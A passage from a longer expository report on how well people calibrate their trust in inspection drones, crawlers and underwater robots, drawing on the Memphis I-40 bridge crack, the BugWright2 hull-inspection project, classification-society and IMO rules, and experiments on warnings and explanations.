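He gave a different explanation in ENR's *Arkansas DOT Rejects Terminated Employee Safety Concerns Over Incomplete Bridge Inspection*, claiming that safety problems with the inspection equipment had kept him from spotting the fracture. His manager denied this. ARDOT's later After Action Report also found faults in the organisation. According to Equipment World's *Inspection Failure*, managers had not acted on staff concerns, and inspection reports lacked detail. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported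 that ARDOT rotated inspectors on paper while one man kept inspecting the same spans.

Because inspectors were not rotated, the same man did four of the five inspections, which made repeating them less useful. If he could not reach the girder or did not look at it closely, he would miss the crack each time. Five independent inspections, each with an even chance of finding the crack, would all miss it only 1 time in 32. A manager who treated the five clean reports as independent would therefore have trusted them too much.

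Trusting a recording means believing that it shows the structure accurately, and there is no sign that anyone at ARDOT or Michael Baker doubted the drone footage. The drone moved safely, covered the damaged area and recorded it correctly, which are three of the four things a person may trust a robot for. The fourth, interpretation, was missing because it was nobody's job to examine the girder in the video, so more trust in drones or a better camera would not have helped.

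If people have little trust in a recording, they need evidence that the camera can resolve cracks of the size that matters. If the problem is lack of attention, someone should list the parts that a reviewer must examine and record which ones nobody has examined. Without that record, an owner might later assume that a drone had inspected the whole bridge in 2019 and found nothing wrong with the girder.

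A federal review of ARDOT's inspection programme ended with 18 recommendations, on matters such as quality control, inspection procedures and resources, and 18 commendations.

### Looking at a defect without reporting it

Unlike the Memphis inspections, a small experiment by Jimenez Gil and colleagues recorded where people looked. Eight graduate students in structural engineering each had up to 15 minutes to steer a simulated drone around a virtual three-span concrete bridge and photograph any defects. The researchers had placed 24 defects on the model, and an eye tracker below the screen followed each student's gaze.

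The students viewed between 58% and 85% of the bridge. Jimenez Gil and colleagues call this range relatively narrow and note that students with similar coverage did not necessarily perform similarly. The students looked at between 17 and 23 defects but photographed only 13 to 18. On average, they looked at about 20 and photographed about 17, so they left three or four of the defects they looked at unreported.

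The eye tracker cannot show why a student failed to photograph a defect. The student may have looked at it without recognising it, or recognised it and not taken a picture. The type of defect mattered, since all eight students found the scouring and the spalling, where concrete has broken away, but none photographed the hairline cracks on one column. An accurate log of a camera, or even an inspector's gaze, passing over the column would not have shown whether it was cracked.

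Search habits may affect how many defects a student finds. One student spread attention widely and documented 13 defects. Another returned more often to areas already viewed and documented 18, but also scored higher on a test of spatial ability, so the rechecking may not explain the difference. Across the group, students who spent more of the session scanning the whole scene found fewer defects.

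These correlations are weak evidence because the researchers made many comparisons, as in the study of railway signallers. About 14 of the 144 would pass their threshold by chance. They found 21 stronger associations and present them as ideas for larger studies. The participants were also students inspecting a virtual bridge, where missing a crack had no consequences.

The experiment is relevant to drone inspection in one practical way, because the students had to fly and inspect at the same time. Jimenez Gil and colleagues cite research in which people's movement and gaze slowed while they were thinking hard. They also cite Dalilian and colleagues' earlier study of AI-assisted inspection on a virtual bridge, which found that drone piloting experience was associated with accuracy. A poor result from a drone inspection may therefore reflect the pilot's workload rather than the camera, and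 a bridge owner could test this by having a second person review the footage.

### Software that checks every image

Crack-detecting software can do some of the close examination that the Memphis footage never received. Typically, people mark cracks in thousands of photographs, and a neural network learns from these examples to mark similar patterns in new ones. An inspector then reviews the marked images. Jimenez Gil and colleagues wrote in 2026 that bridge owners are increasingly using drones to collect data, along with digital models and virtual inspection environments, and these produce far more images than a person can study closely.

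Suppose such software had checked one frame per second of the five-hour Memphis video, or 18,000 frames. If the crack was visible in 30 frames and the software flagged 20 of them, a reviewer would have had 20 chances to notice it. If the software also wrongly flagged 1% of the other frames, the reviewer would have had to check about 180 false calls too. Checking 200 images is much quicker than watching five hours of video, but only one in ten would show the crack. On a sound bridge, every flagged image would be a false call, and a reviewer who had been through several such batches might well stop looking carefully.

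The error rates in this example are invented, and real ones depend heavily on the bridge. A network trained on clean concrete may mistake stains, joints or the marks left by wooden moulds for cracks, and it may miss a crack in painted steel. If the developers divided photographs of the same bridges between training and testing, the test measures performance on familiar structures, and the results may not apply to other bridges.

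Jimenez Gil and colleagues ran into the same problem with software for a different task. They trained several models to classify three-second stretches of each session as scanning, close inspection or navigation. The combined models were right 96% of the time on new stretches from the same eight people, but 72% of the time on a person whose data they had not been trained on. We can't tell from this how large the drop would be for crack detection, but it shows that a high score on familiar material can be a poor guide to performance elsewhere.

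An owner should therefore ask for results on whole bridges that the developers kept out of training, with separate figures for concrete and steel and for clean and dirty surfaces. If there are none, low trust in the software when it finds no defects is well calibrated until a local trial gives better evidence.

### What a person still has to do

The US National Bridge Inspection Standards, as revised in 2022, still require hands-on inspection of "nonredundant steel tension members", parts whose failure could bring down some or all of the bridge, such as the Memphis tie girder. Hands-on means within arm's length, so drone footage alone does not meet the requirement, although it can help inspectors decide where to look. Michael Baker was due to begin a hands-on inspection of the Memphis bridge in April 2023, with lane closures, according to the State of Arkansas' *Inspection of Interstate 40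 Mississippi River Bridge to Cause Lane Closures* (2023).

The 2001 trials showed that inspectors can miss cracks even from within arm's length, and close access does not reveal cracks that have not reached the outside. Santosuosso and colleagues recommend ultrasonic testing of the Memphis girder welds about every ten years in addition to arm's-length inspection, because other small cracks may exist on the inside of the box. A drone camera could not have detected the two large cracks before they broke through the outer face, so a clean result from a drone supports trust only in the visible surface.

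### What professionals say they trust

*What Makes Infrastructure Professionals Trust Explainable AI?* (Nandi, 2026) describes a study that used questionnaires to examine trust among infrastructure professionals. The study, *Socio-technical determinants of explainable artificial intelligence for infrastructure decision support*, appeared in *Scientific Reports*, which had released it before final editing.

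The researchers approached engineers, planners, project managers, technical specialists and consultants in government bodies, infrastructure companies, consulting firms and technology vendors. Three academics and two practitioners checked the questionnaire, and 30 professionals tried it out before the main survey. Participants rated statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The statements covered six subjects:

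- how visible an AI system's workings are
- whether users can follow the reasoning behind its outputs
- who is accountable for decisions
- how ready the organisation is for digital tools
- trust in explainable AI
- the quality of infrastructure decisions

Transparent algorithms, clear explanations and accountability were associated with higher trust and better ratings of decision quality. Digital readiness was also associated with better ratings of decision quality, but it did not increase trust in the same way. The result for explanations resembles what Balfe and colleagues found among railway signallers, whose understanding of their system was related to how much they let it run without intervening. It also fits an argument that Emaminejad and Akhavian (2021) make in *Trustworthy AI and Robotics and the Implications for the AEC Industry*, a review of 484 publications on trust in AI and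 robots and their use in construction. They suggest that transparency may matter most in this industry because companies usually buy such systems from outside developers and cannot see how they work.

The survey's six subjects do not include a system's actual accuracy, so the survey cannot show whether anyone's trust is calibrated. Two engineers could give identical answers even if one's software finds most cracks and the other's misses most of them.

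The measure of decision quality has the same weakness because professionals rate their own decisions. An inspector who misses nearly every weld crack can sincerely rate their inspections as good, because nobody tells them about the cracks they missed. People who like a system may also give it high marks on every question, which would make ratings of explanation, trust and decision quality correlate even if explanations improved nothing. Experiments that vary the explanation and check the resulting decisions are a better test of whether explanations improve decisions.

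Researchers could easily add a test of calibration to such a survey. They could show each participant photographs of surfaces whose condition they had already established, along with the software's verdict on each, and record which verdicts the participant accepted. Some photographs should come from bridges unlike those the software was trained on, so that the researchers can see whether people accept fewer of its verdicts where it is less accurate.

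## Ship hulls: what surveyors and owners need before they rely on robots

The organisations involved in inspecting a ship's hull each have their own reasons to trust or doubt a robot. The owner keeps the ship in repair and pays for the inspection. A classification society, which writes technical rules for ships, sends a surveyor to check that the hull meets them. The flag state, the country that registers the ship, has to enforce international safety conventions and often delegates the work to the same classification society. The largest societies belong to the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), whose members cover more than 90% of the world's cargo tonnage, according to *Recent developments in remote inspections of ship structures* (Poggi, Gaggero and colleagues, 2020).

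### A hull survey step by step

Surveyors examine a hull on a five-year cycle. Annual surveys take a day or two and are mainly visual. An intermediate survey midway through the cycle takes three or four days and adds the ship's bottom and a few tanks. The special survey at the end of the cycle takes one or two weeks and covers every compartment.

Each survey has three phases: preparation, operation and reporting. During preparation, the owner cleans and lights the tanks and holds, and ventilates them because the air in a closed tank can kill. The owner also provides ladders or cherry pickers so that the surveyor can reach high steel. The surveyor works from a checklist for that type and age of ship. If the owner wants to use robots, the owner and the classification society first discuss whether they suit the job. The owner then appoints an approved supplier, which writes an inspection plan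 and a risk assessment, and the society reviews the survey plan.

The operation phase starts with an overall survey, in which the surveyor looks at the structure from a distance to find problem areas. The surveyor then does a close-up survey of critical areas, normally within arm's reach of the steel, and records cracks and other local damage. An approved company measures plate thickness, and the surveyor usually sees the readings the same day. When a drone replaces a cherry picker, a pilot flies it while the surveyor watches the live video and asks for a closer look at anything suspicious.

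In the reporting phase, the supplier sends its report and data to the owner and the society. The surveyor decides whether these are good enough or whether someone must enter the tank. The surveyor then credits the items, which means recording that they meet the rules.

Poggi and colleagues argue that decades of rules, training and experience have kept human error in ship surveys acceptably low. They think a robot does not have to beat a surveyor but must provide information of at least the same quality. Their claim about human error is worth checking, because experienced inspectors missed nearly all the weld cracks in the 2001 bridge trials. Ship surveyors may do better, but only a trial on known defects can show that. Poggi and colleagues worked on ROBINS, an EU project that built a test facility where people and robots could be compared under repeatable conditions.

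### The BugWright2 robots

BugWright2, another EU project, aimed to use three kinds of robot on the same hull. It ran from January 2020 to March 2024, according to *BugWright2*, a page on a German research portal. *Robots conduct ship hull inspection*, on the EU's research information service CORDIS, describes small aerial drones and underwater vehicles that survey the hull, and teams of crawlers with magnetic wheels that drive on the steel. The robots were to look for corrosion using cameras and sound, and clean the surface where necessary.

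Drones and crawlers raise different doubts. A drone gives a surveyor a picture of the side of the ship but no measurement of the steel behind the paint. A crawler can measure the thickness of a plate, but the reading is useful only if the surveyor knows where the crawler took it. Poggi and colleagues report that ultra-wideband radio, a common method of positioning inside ships, can be accurate to 2 cm in ideal conditions, but only to about 50 cm without a clear line of sight. A 50 cm error could put a thin patch on the wrong side of a stiffener in the survey record. At the next survey, someone might measure sound steel at the recorded spot and conclude that the first reading was wrong.

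Underwater vehicles have the hardest navigation problem, because GPS does not work under water and a smooth hull has few features that a camera or sonar can navigate by. A vehicle could therefore take sharp pictures and still miss a strip of the hull. The University of Klagenfurt's *Using robots to inspect and clean ships* describes trials on passenger ships from the Wörthersee, an Austrian lake.

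### What 23 maritime experts expected

Researchers in BugWright2 held hour-long video interviews with 23 maritime experts about what they would need from robotic inspection systems. The experts were volunteers and included ship inspectors and people from shipyards, service suppliers and shipowners. The researchers sorted their statements by theme, so the results show which concerns came up but not how common they are among surveyors. The experts were also mostly describing what they expected of robots, not reporting on years of working with them.

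The experts wanted different levels of autonomy for different tasks, with people choosing the areas to inspect and making the final judgement on whether the ship is seaworthy. They expected crawlers to work fairly independently and aerial drones less so, perhaps because a crawler that loses its signal stays on the plate while a drone may fall. They could not yet say how independent underwater vehicles should be, given the problems with video and positioning.

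The experts also wanted people to feel in control of the robots and to be able to intervene based on experience or intuition. But they wanted the robots to be independent enough for people to do other work during the inspection. These goals conflict because someone who turns to other work loses track of what the robots are doing and is slower to take over when something goes wrong. The human-factors engineer Mica Endsley uses the term "automation conundrum" for this problem, in which operators become less able to step in as a system becomes more reliable and independent.

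One proposal from the interviews was that a robot should warn its user when it runs into trouble. This helps only with problems the robot can detect. A crawler can detect that its probe has lost contact with the plate, but it won't warn the surveyor about a wrong reading that looks normal, so the surveyor still has to check some readings that raised no alarm.

One expert described ship inspection as a traditional and rigid field with little trust in technology. The researchers concluded that the industry needs a change of culture. That would be right if surveyors were more sceptical than the evidence warranted, but the interviews did not compare their trust with any robot's performance. A surveyor who has seen no test results for a new crawler has good reason not to trust it much, and showing surveyors the results would help more than a campaign to change their attitudes.

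The experts saw a risk in involving users in testing too early or too late. Early trials can expose users to failures that lower their trust, while late trials presumably leave them little chance to change the design. A developer could reduce the risk of early trials by telling participants which functions are unfinished, so that a prototype's navigation failure does not lower their trust in its thickness probe.

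The experts asked for realistic expectations, with precise examples of what the robots can and cannot do, especially in navigation and positioning. Yet one wanted a reliability of "100 out of 100", which no inspection method achieves. A crawler that measured 99% of 2,000 points correctly would still get 20 wrong, and a surveyor who expected no errors might reject the whole survey. The surveyor would benefit more from knowing beforehand that about 20 readings will be wrong and that most will be on, for example, pitted plates.

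### Human, technological and organisational factors

The researchers sort what they learned into human, technological and organisational factors. In 2022 the project's psychologists also published 14 factsheets on what makes people accept such robots, in *Human-Robot Teams* (Schauffel, Gründling and colleagues, 2022). The factsheets draw on the interviews and earlier research but have not been peer-reviewed. The table lists examples of each type of factor and what they mean for the design of the work and the interface.

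| Factors | Examples from ship inspection | What they mean for design |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Experience, skills, the need for control, new jobs such as flying drones and calibrating robots | A person can interrupt a mission at any time; training and certification cover the new jobs |
| Technological | Reliability, positioning, warnings, a safe mode, proximity sensors | The interface shows where and how well the robot took each reading, and warns of problems it can detect |
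| Organisational | Legal rules, rigid customs, the right to decide | People choose the areas and judge the results; users join the development while it can still change |

The grouping is useful because the same behaviour can have a cause in any of the three groups. If a surveyor sends a technician to repeat a crawler's measurements, the surveyor may never have learned how the crawler works, the crawler may have recorded its position badly, or the classification society may not accept the supplier's report. Training would solve only the first problem. Anyone who measured trust and found it low would need to find the cause before choosing a remedy.

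Interface design also depends on what the person has to decide. Suppose a plate was 16 mm thick when new and the owner must replace it once it is thinner than 12.8 mm. A crawler accurate to within 0.5 mm reads 15.5 mm at one point and 13.1 mm at another. The plate is thick enough at the first point even if the reading is off by the full 0.5 mm, but at the second it could be as thin as 12.6 mm. The surveyor therefore has reason to repeat only the second measurement, although the crawler was equally accurate both times. An interface that showed each reading's distance from the limit and its margin of error would make clear which measurement to repeat, but a single reliability score for the crawler would not.

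### Trust among several people and several robots

Most research on trust in robots concerns one person and one machine. A hull survey with an operator, a surveyor, an owner's representative and three types of robot has nine pairings of person and robot type, and the people also have to trust each other. Schroepfer, Schauffel and colleagues (2023), in *Trust and Acceptance of Multi-Robot Systems "in the Wild"*, point out that these people start with different levels of trust in the same robot because their roles, experience and technical knowledge differ, and that their trust may diverge further as they see different things happen.

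In a roadmap paper, researchers from the groups in Metz and Trier that worked on BugWright2 propose to calibrate everyone's trust by giving the team an accurate, shared mental model of each robot. Team members would then have the same idea of what the robot does, what it needs and where it fails.

Schroepfer and colleagues think that a group has an advantage in calibrating trust over a lone user, who can learn only from the robot. Someone who sees a crawler move erratically might suspect a fault, but may decide the movement is normal if the operator looks unconcerned. Seeing the crawler work alongside a drone may also change an observer's view of it.

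An operator may look unconcerned because they have stopped paying attention, not because the robot is working well. A drone flying well is also no evidence that the crawler measures accurately. A mistaken idea can spread through a team the same way a correct one does, and it is then harder to notice because nobody disagrees.

The first of the roadmap's four practical parts is cross-training, in which team members teach each other about their work. Before an inspection, the engineers who built the robots explain what each one can do. This lets surveyors and shipyard staff talk directly with people who know the machines. Those engineers may also be the most optimistic about the robots, so they should bring test results, including the conditions in which the robots failed.

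The next step is briefing and debriefing. The team meets before the task to compare what each person expects, and again at set points to resolve differences in understanding. A useful debriefing would go through particular readings. If the crawler lost contact on a weld that the surveyor assumed it had measured, the team can mark the gap and send someone to measure the weld.

In the third part, which the project calls Task-Specific Elaboration and Visualization, the team maps the task. Participants break a job such as measuring plate thickness into steps and draw who does what, what depends on what, and what happens if something unusual occurs. The drawing shows where their ideas differ. For example, an owner may have assumed that the supplier checks the calibration on board, while the supplier expected the surveyor to ask for it.

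Finally, each role needs an interface fitted to it. The project built a web-based display that let everyone see the state of all the robots from any device on the network, in whichever form suited them, including virtual and augmented reality. An operator might need battery levels and probe contact, while a surveyor needs the position and quality of the readings. This tailoring should not hide problems from anyone, because if only the operator's screen shows that a crawler skipped a plate, the surveyor won't know the survey is incomplete.

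### Whether shared models calibrate trust

Schroepfer and colleagues write in their roadmap that repeated debriefings led to greater cohesion and "more calibrated trust levels" in the project. They give no measurements or comparison group to support this, so the claim rests on the judgement of people who designed the method. A test would need to measure how well each robot performed each task, ask people how much they trusted it before and after the debriefings, and compare them with people who had none. The Trier and Metz groups do not appear to have run such a test since.

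A cohesive team can also be poorly calibrated. In an invented example, a crawler finds 40% of the cracks under thick paint. Before a debriefing, the operator thinks it finds 45%, the surveyor 70% and the owner's representative 95%. They discuss it and settle on 70%. They now agree, but their average error is still 30 percentage points, and the operator's estimate is 25 points worse than before. A debriefing improves calibration if the team looks at the crawler's record or gives more weight to the person who knows the crawler best. If the team only averages opinions, the debriefing may make everyone more confident but no more accurate.

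*TIP* (2023), a study of trust in teams with several people and several robots, offers a design that researchers could adapt. Two people each worked with one of two drones, assigned at random in each session. Afterwards, each person rated their trust in their own drone from 0 to 1 and told their teammate the rating. Each then rated their trust in the teammate's drone and in the teammate. This separates what people learn from using a robot from what they learn from a colleague. On a hull, researchers could give one crawler a known fault, let only the operator experience it, and see whether the surveyor's trust falls by the right amount after the operator's debriefing.

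Such a study should also use teams that have just met, because a class surveyor may work with a different supplier on each ship. People give a newly formed team provisional trust, called *swift trust*, and *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024) notes that it may be fragile after a setback. A surveyor on a two-day annual survey cannot hold regular debriefings over several years, as BugWright2 did.

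Training before the visit could partly replace them. The University of Bamberg's *TRUST* project is developing virtual-reality training in which a user takes the place of an inspection robot. The training aims to build trust while making the robot's limits clear enough to prevent overtrust. The project plans to test the training with students and business professionals, whose results may differ from those of surveyors who are responsible for a ship.

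### The trust ecosystem

Briefings and interfaces do little to help a surveyor who doubts the supplier's data or does not know whether the rules allow its use. In *Building a trust ecosystem for remote inspection technologies in ship hull inspections* (2022), Aspasia Pastra, Nathalie Schauffel, Thomas Ellwart and Tafsir Johansson argue that trust in inspection robots depends above all on technical robustness and safety, data governance (who owns, checks, stores and shares the data), and regulation and policies. They add that trust may vary with the user's skills, the age and type of the ship, and conditions such as underwater visibility.

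The robot is one part of what a surveyor relies on. A thickness reading also depends on the supplier's calibration, software and report, and a fault in any of them can spoil a good measurement. Surveyors therefore need to know about all three to judge how much to trust the reading.

However, the different parts of the ecosystem supply different kinds of evidence. Robustness can include getting the same result on a second run, but a badly calibrated probe that reads 1 mm too thick will do so every time. Secure data can also be wrong. Regulation justifies more trust only if approval depends on tests that resemble the job ahead. A certificate that a supplier has trained pilots and a sound safety plan is little evidence that its drone can show a fatigue crack through a layer of rust.

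A small survey gives some support to the emphasis on rules. Pastra, Johansson and colleagues (2024), in *BUGWRIGHT2 remote inspection techniques in medium and small-sized Scandinavian ports*, questioned 17 port security officers at a training seminar in April 2023, after a presentation of the project. Asked whether they considered drones and remotely operated underwater vehicles trustworthy, 41% were neutral and 35% answered "rather yes". All agreed that ports need a global framework for using the machines. Only 24% of the ports used underwater vehicles, so many of the officers were judging a technology their port did not have. The officers also work in port security, and a general question about trustworthiness can't show whether they would accept a robot's report on a hull.

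### What classification societies accept

The rules distinguish remote inspection from remote survey, which people often confuse. In a remote inspection, a drone, crawler or underwater vehicle is sent to the steel while the surveyor attends the ship. In a remote survey, the surveyor is not on board and examines the ship through a video link, photographs or documents. The crew can carry out a remote survey with a smartphone and no robot.

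Classification societies have accepted remote inspection case by case for years. Poggi and colleagues describe it as an aid to the attending surveyor, who can demand a traditional inspection if the robot's results are unsatisfactory. In May 2026, the Maritime Safety Committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted amendments to the IMO's code for surveys of bulk carriers and oil tankers. The amendments allow robots to be used for close-up surveys from 1 January 2028, according to the *IMO MSC 111 Meeting summary* (2026) by LISCR, the company that runs the Liberian ship registry.

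The committee kept the old standard as the benchmark, so a robot must provide a level of inspection equivalent to examination within reach of hand. A surveyor must still be on board, and firms that operate the robots need certification. The accompanying non-mandatory guidelines cover live video, equipment checks before the inspection, confirmatory surveys and cases in which a person must still examine the steel up close. LISCR stresses that inspections under these rules are not remote surveys.

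IACS's *Remote Classification Surveys* (2022), which its members have applied since January 2023, allows remote surveys for a list of items that includes minor hull damage, the loss of an anchor, the underwater survey of the bottom, and parts of periodical surveys. It excludes the extra items that belong to initial and renewal surveys. Most items on the list require live video. The surveyor can refuse to credit the result or insist on going aboard. Software that uses AI to recognise defects may support the surveyor's decision, but the classification society has to evaluate and accept it in each case. IACS (2026) still listed the March 2022 text as current in January 2026.

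IACS requires a remote survey to give the same level of assurance as one with a surveyor on board, but does not define that level numerically. Proving equivalence takes a large trial. If surveyors on board found 45 of 50 known defects and surveyors watching video found 43 of 50 similar ones, the true detection rate on video could still be anywhere from 17 percentage points lower to 9 points higher. With 500 defects in each group and the same percentages, the range would narrow to between 8 points lower and no difference. Without trials of that size, equivalence is a matter of professional judgement by surveyors who do not find out what the video failed to show.

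The IMO's rules for remote surveys are still in progress. In July 2025 an IMO sub-committee completed guidance that requires the flag state to approve the survey plan and bans remote surveys of the same item two years running, according to *IMO III 11* (2025) by DNV, a Norwegian classification society. The guidance also rules out remote surveys for the main safety certificates of passenger ships. The ban on consecutive remote surveys limits how long an error can last, because a surveyor will check the item in person by the following year for defects that a camera cannot show.

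In July 2026 the sub-committee agreed to mark every item in the IMO's survey guidelines as eligible, conditionally eligible or not eligible for remote survey. *Brief* (2026), from the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), another classification society, explains that a conditionally eligible item qualifies only if an approved supplier has physically examined it within the same survey window. Eligible items still need a risk assessment and the flag state's approval. The sub-committee aims to finish the text in summer 2027, for use from January 2028.

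This item-by-item approach resembles well-calibrated trust, which also varies by task. It could also account for the ship's condition, which is left to the risk assessment, since the same item can be easy to judge on a new, clean ship and impossible on an old one with failing paint. The stakes also vary. IACS (2025) reports talks with Australia's maritime authority about using remote surveys to clear defects serious enough for a port to detain a ship, where a wrong decision could send an unsafe ship back to sea.

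### Who answers for the ship's condition

The surveyor who credits an item makes the decision, whoever or whatever collected the evidence. When the classification society acts for a flag state, the flag state keeps legal responsibility for the certificate. In a remote survey, IACS makes the owner responsible for the completeness and accuracy of the information, but the surveyor remains responsible for the final evaluation even if the ship's master or chief engineer has signed a statement.

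Because of this division, a surveyor who answers for the result but did not choose the supplier may repeat a reading they believe is correct. This shows caution about the consequences, not mistrust of the robot. The owner has the opposite incentive, because robots save money. The ROBINS project estimated that they could save €190 million on surveys of large bulk carriers. An owner's enthusiasm for a crawler is therefore weak evidence that it measures well.

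*Maritime remote inspection technology in hull survey & inspection* (2021), a paper on EU law, finds that liability is difficult to apportion because so many parties are involved. If a crawler reads 14 mm where a plate is only 11 mm thick and the plate later buckles, the maker may have sold a faulty sensor, the supplier may have set it wrongly for the paint, the owner may have left the steel dirty, or the surveyor may have accepted a reading that needed a check. Under the EU's 1985 product liability directive, a maker is liable for damage from a defective product but can avoid liability by showing, for example, that the defect probably arose after the sale. A new directive, which expressly counts software as a product, will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

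Legal scholars in BugWright2 recommend contracts that name the liable party for events such as a drone falling or hitting the ship. Disputes over missed defects are harder to settle because the damage may appear years after the survey, when the parties will need to know what the robot recorded. IACS requires societies to keep enough digital information to support the survey decision, but they need not save live video unless the surveyor thinks it necessary. If the surveyor saw no defect, there may be no footage to show whether one was visible. Keeping the video and raw signals until the next special survey would help settle such disputes and let a society count the defects its surveyors missed on screen.

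## Drones and underwater vehicles: experiments with warnings and explanations

The maritime experts in BugWright2 wanted a robot to warn its user when it runs into trouble. Users who keep relying on a robot after its performance drops may need a different kind of warning. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested this kind of warning with a simulated drone that inspects a road for potholes. Other researchers have tested explanations, apologies and staged failures. Many of these experiments show only whether people's trust in a robot rose or fell, not whether it became more accurate.

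### Inferring overtrust from a choice

Asking people how much they trust a drone interrupts their work, so Okamura and Yamada infer it from what people do. At each inspection point, a person either leaves the inspection to the drone or examines the image and decides alone. The method uses four probabilities:

- P_auto: the chance that the drone gets the inspection right
- P_trust: the person's estimate of P_auto
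- P_man: the chance that the person gets it right by hand
- P̂_man: the person's estimate of P_man, or self-confidence

In principle, people overtrust the drone whenever P_trust is higher than P_auto. Since nobody can observe P_trust directly, Okamura and Yamada use a rule that compares the drone with the person:

- Overtrust: P_trust > P̂_man and P_man > P_auto
- Undertrust: P_trust < P̂_man and P_man < P_auto

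Someone who leaves the inspection to the drone presumably expects it to do better than they would. Checking whether they are right requires separate information about how well the drone and the person perform in the current conditions.

Suppose a person gets 75% of inspections right by hand, while the drone gets 90% right in good weather and 50% in a storm. The person overtrusts the drone if they leave the inspection to it in the storm, and undertrusts it if they inspect by hand in good weather.

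The rule detects bad choices, which do not always come from misjudging the drone's accuracy. Someone in the storm might believe that the drone is right 70% of the time and that they would be right 75% of the time. They overestimate the drone by 20 percentage points, but the rule does not count this as overtrust because they inspect by hand. Another person might know that the drone is right only 50% of the time but think they would be right 40% of the time. They leave the inspection to the drone, so the rule counts this as overtrust, even though they estimate its accuracy correctly. That person needs evidence of their own skill more than a warning about the drone.

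People also rely on machines to save time or effort. To allow for this, Okamura and Yamada suggest multiplying P_man by a coefficient, γ, that represents how much the person wants to do the task by hand. With a γ of 0.6, a P_man of 75% counts as 45%, which is below the drone's 50%, so relying on the drone in the storm no longer counts as overtrust. The adjustment makes sense for someone with more important work to do, but on a pressure vessel it could excuse an inspector who was merely in a hurry.

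### Four warnings in a thunderstorm

Okamura and Yamada recruited 194 people online to fly a simulated drone along a route with 30 checkpoints, 10 of which had potholes. Participants had 8.5 minutes to inspect 22 checkpoints. They were told that people got 75% of manual inspections right on average, and that the drone was very reliable, though its reliability could vary with weather and sunlight. An on-screen indicator showed its current reliability throughout. Participants never learned whether an inspection had been correct, as would usually be the case on a real road.

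After a short training flight, participants inspected six checkpoints in good weather, when the drone was right 90% of the time. A thunderstorm then darkened the screen and the drone's reliability fell to 50%. The system issued a warning if a participant left an inspection to the drone in the storm and had already done so at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. A control group received no warnings, and each of the other groups received one of four cues:

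- a red warning triangle
- a tone that fell from 400 to 250 Hz
- a speech balloon with the words "This choice might not be a good idea"
- an animated drone with cartoon eyes

The table shows the results for the 116 people who inspected at least 15 checkpoints. The storm figures cover the last six of these checkpoints, when warnings could appear. As in Peters and Scharlau's experiments, d′ measures how well people told the two categories apart, here roads with and without potholes.

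| Warning | People | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | d′, storm | Correct, storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 15% | 22% | 0.38 | 60% |
| Red triangle | 18 | 11% | 37% | 0.52 | 62% |
| Falling tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 0.61 | 65% |
| Words | 29 | 17% | 63% | 0.92 | 72% |
| Cartoon drone | 19 | 20% | 37% | 0.54 | 62% |

People who got no warning could see the storm and the fall in the reliability indicator, but their rate of inspection by hand rose only from 15% to 22%, which was not statistically significant. All four groups with warnings inspected by hand significantly more often in the storm than before it. But only the group that saw the words differed significantly from the control group in the storm, both in how often they inspected by hand and in d′.

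The differences in the share of correct answers were not significant. That share is also a poor measure of skill here, because two-thirds of the checkpoints had no pothole. Someone who always reported no pothole would have been right about 67% of the time, more often than the control group in the storm.

Even the best warning left a lot of overreliance. Inspections by hand during the storm were right 86% of the time, so a person who had stopped using the drone would probably have scored about that. The group that saw the worded warning still left 37% of inspections to the drone and scored 72%. The control group scored 60%, so the warning closed a little under half of the gap to 86%.

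Okamura and Yamada suggest that the words worked best because they referred to the person's choice, whereas the other cues signalled that something was wrong without pointing to an action. The timing may also have helped, since this warning came immediately after a particular choice. Peters and Scharlau's general advice to be sceptical came before the task and did not help.

Reliance became more accurate, since people used the drone less when it performed worse than they did. The share of the group that needed the verbal warning also fell from 45% at the tenth checkpoint to 7% at the fifteenth, which suggests that people had learned something. But it is unclear whether trust became more accurate, because Okamura and Yamada did not ask participants how much they trusted the drone, and a person can obey a warning without changing their opinion.

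Evidence that cues correct both overtrust and undertrust is more convincing than a result from an experiment that ends in a storm, where a warning that only makes people more cautious could also look useful. In *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, 70 people did a similar pothole task, and a simple cue significantly improved calibration in both cases. Okamura (2020) reports in a doctoral dissertation, *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation*, that the method also worked when the two conditions alternated, and in a third experiment where people continuously navigated a semi-autonomous drone. The dissertation's three experiments all took place online in a simulator.

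The 116-person sample leaves out another 78 people, 40% of those recruited, who flew the drone off course and did not finish in time. The results therefore describe only people who could handle the simulator. Those who struggled with the controls might have relied on the drone more, or had no attention left for a warning.

### Explaining what an underwater vehicle is doing

A warning prompts people to reconsider, but it may not tell them what has changed. Explanations might, particularly for an autonomous underwater vehicle that its operators cannot see and that communicates only intermittently. In *Explainable Autonomy*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) generated explanations for MIRIAM, a chat interface that runs beside the map of a vehicle's mission. An expert watched videos of missions and explained the vehicle's behaviour aloud, and the researchers turned these comments into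 a decision tree. When an operator asks, for example, why the vehicle is spiralling upwards, the system finds the reasons in the tree that fit the mission so far and labels each with high, medium or low confidence.

The researchers varied how many reasons the system gave for the vehicle's behavior and how much detail each reason contained. For example, a short reason for why the vehicle is spiraling is that it is getting a GPS fix. The detailed version adds that it is doing so at the start of a survey to improve the data. A second possible reason is that the vehicle is moving to a safe depth.

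Twenty-one people who worked with software for underwater vehicles each watched three videos with one of three kinds of explanation: several detailed reasons, one detailed reason, or several short ones. After each video, they rated from 1 to 7 how much the explanations had increased their understanding of how the vehicles work and what the vehicles were doing.

Several short reasons received an average rating of 5.86, significantly higher than the 5.31 for several detailed reasons and the 5.00 for a single reason. Trust was highest with several detailed reasons, at 77 out of 100, compared with 72 for several short reasons and 68 for a single reason, but these differences were not significant.

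Chiyah Garcia and colleagues think experts already knew the details and may have found them redundant or distracting. A single reason could also confuse people. In one video, the most likely cause changed as more data arrived, so participants who had received one reason saw the system replace it with another, while those given a list had seen both possibilities from the start. However, the single-reason group's ratings of how well they understood the vehicles rose over the session, and by the third video they were the highest of the three groups. With only seven people in each group, it is hard to say whether the advantage of short lists would last through longer missions.

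The ratings also do not measure whether participants understood the vehicle correctly, because participants judged their own understanding. The experiment is evidence that experts find lists of short reasons helpful, but not that the lists make their mental models or their trust more accurate.

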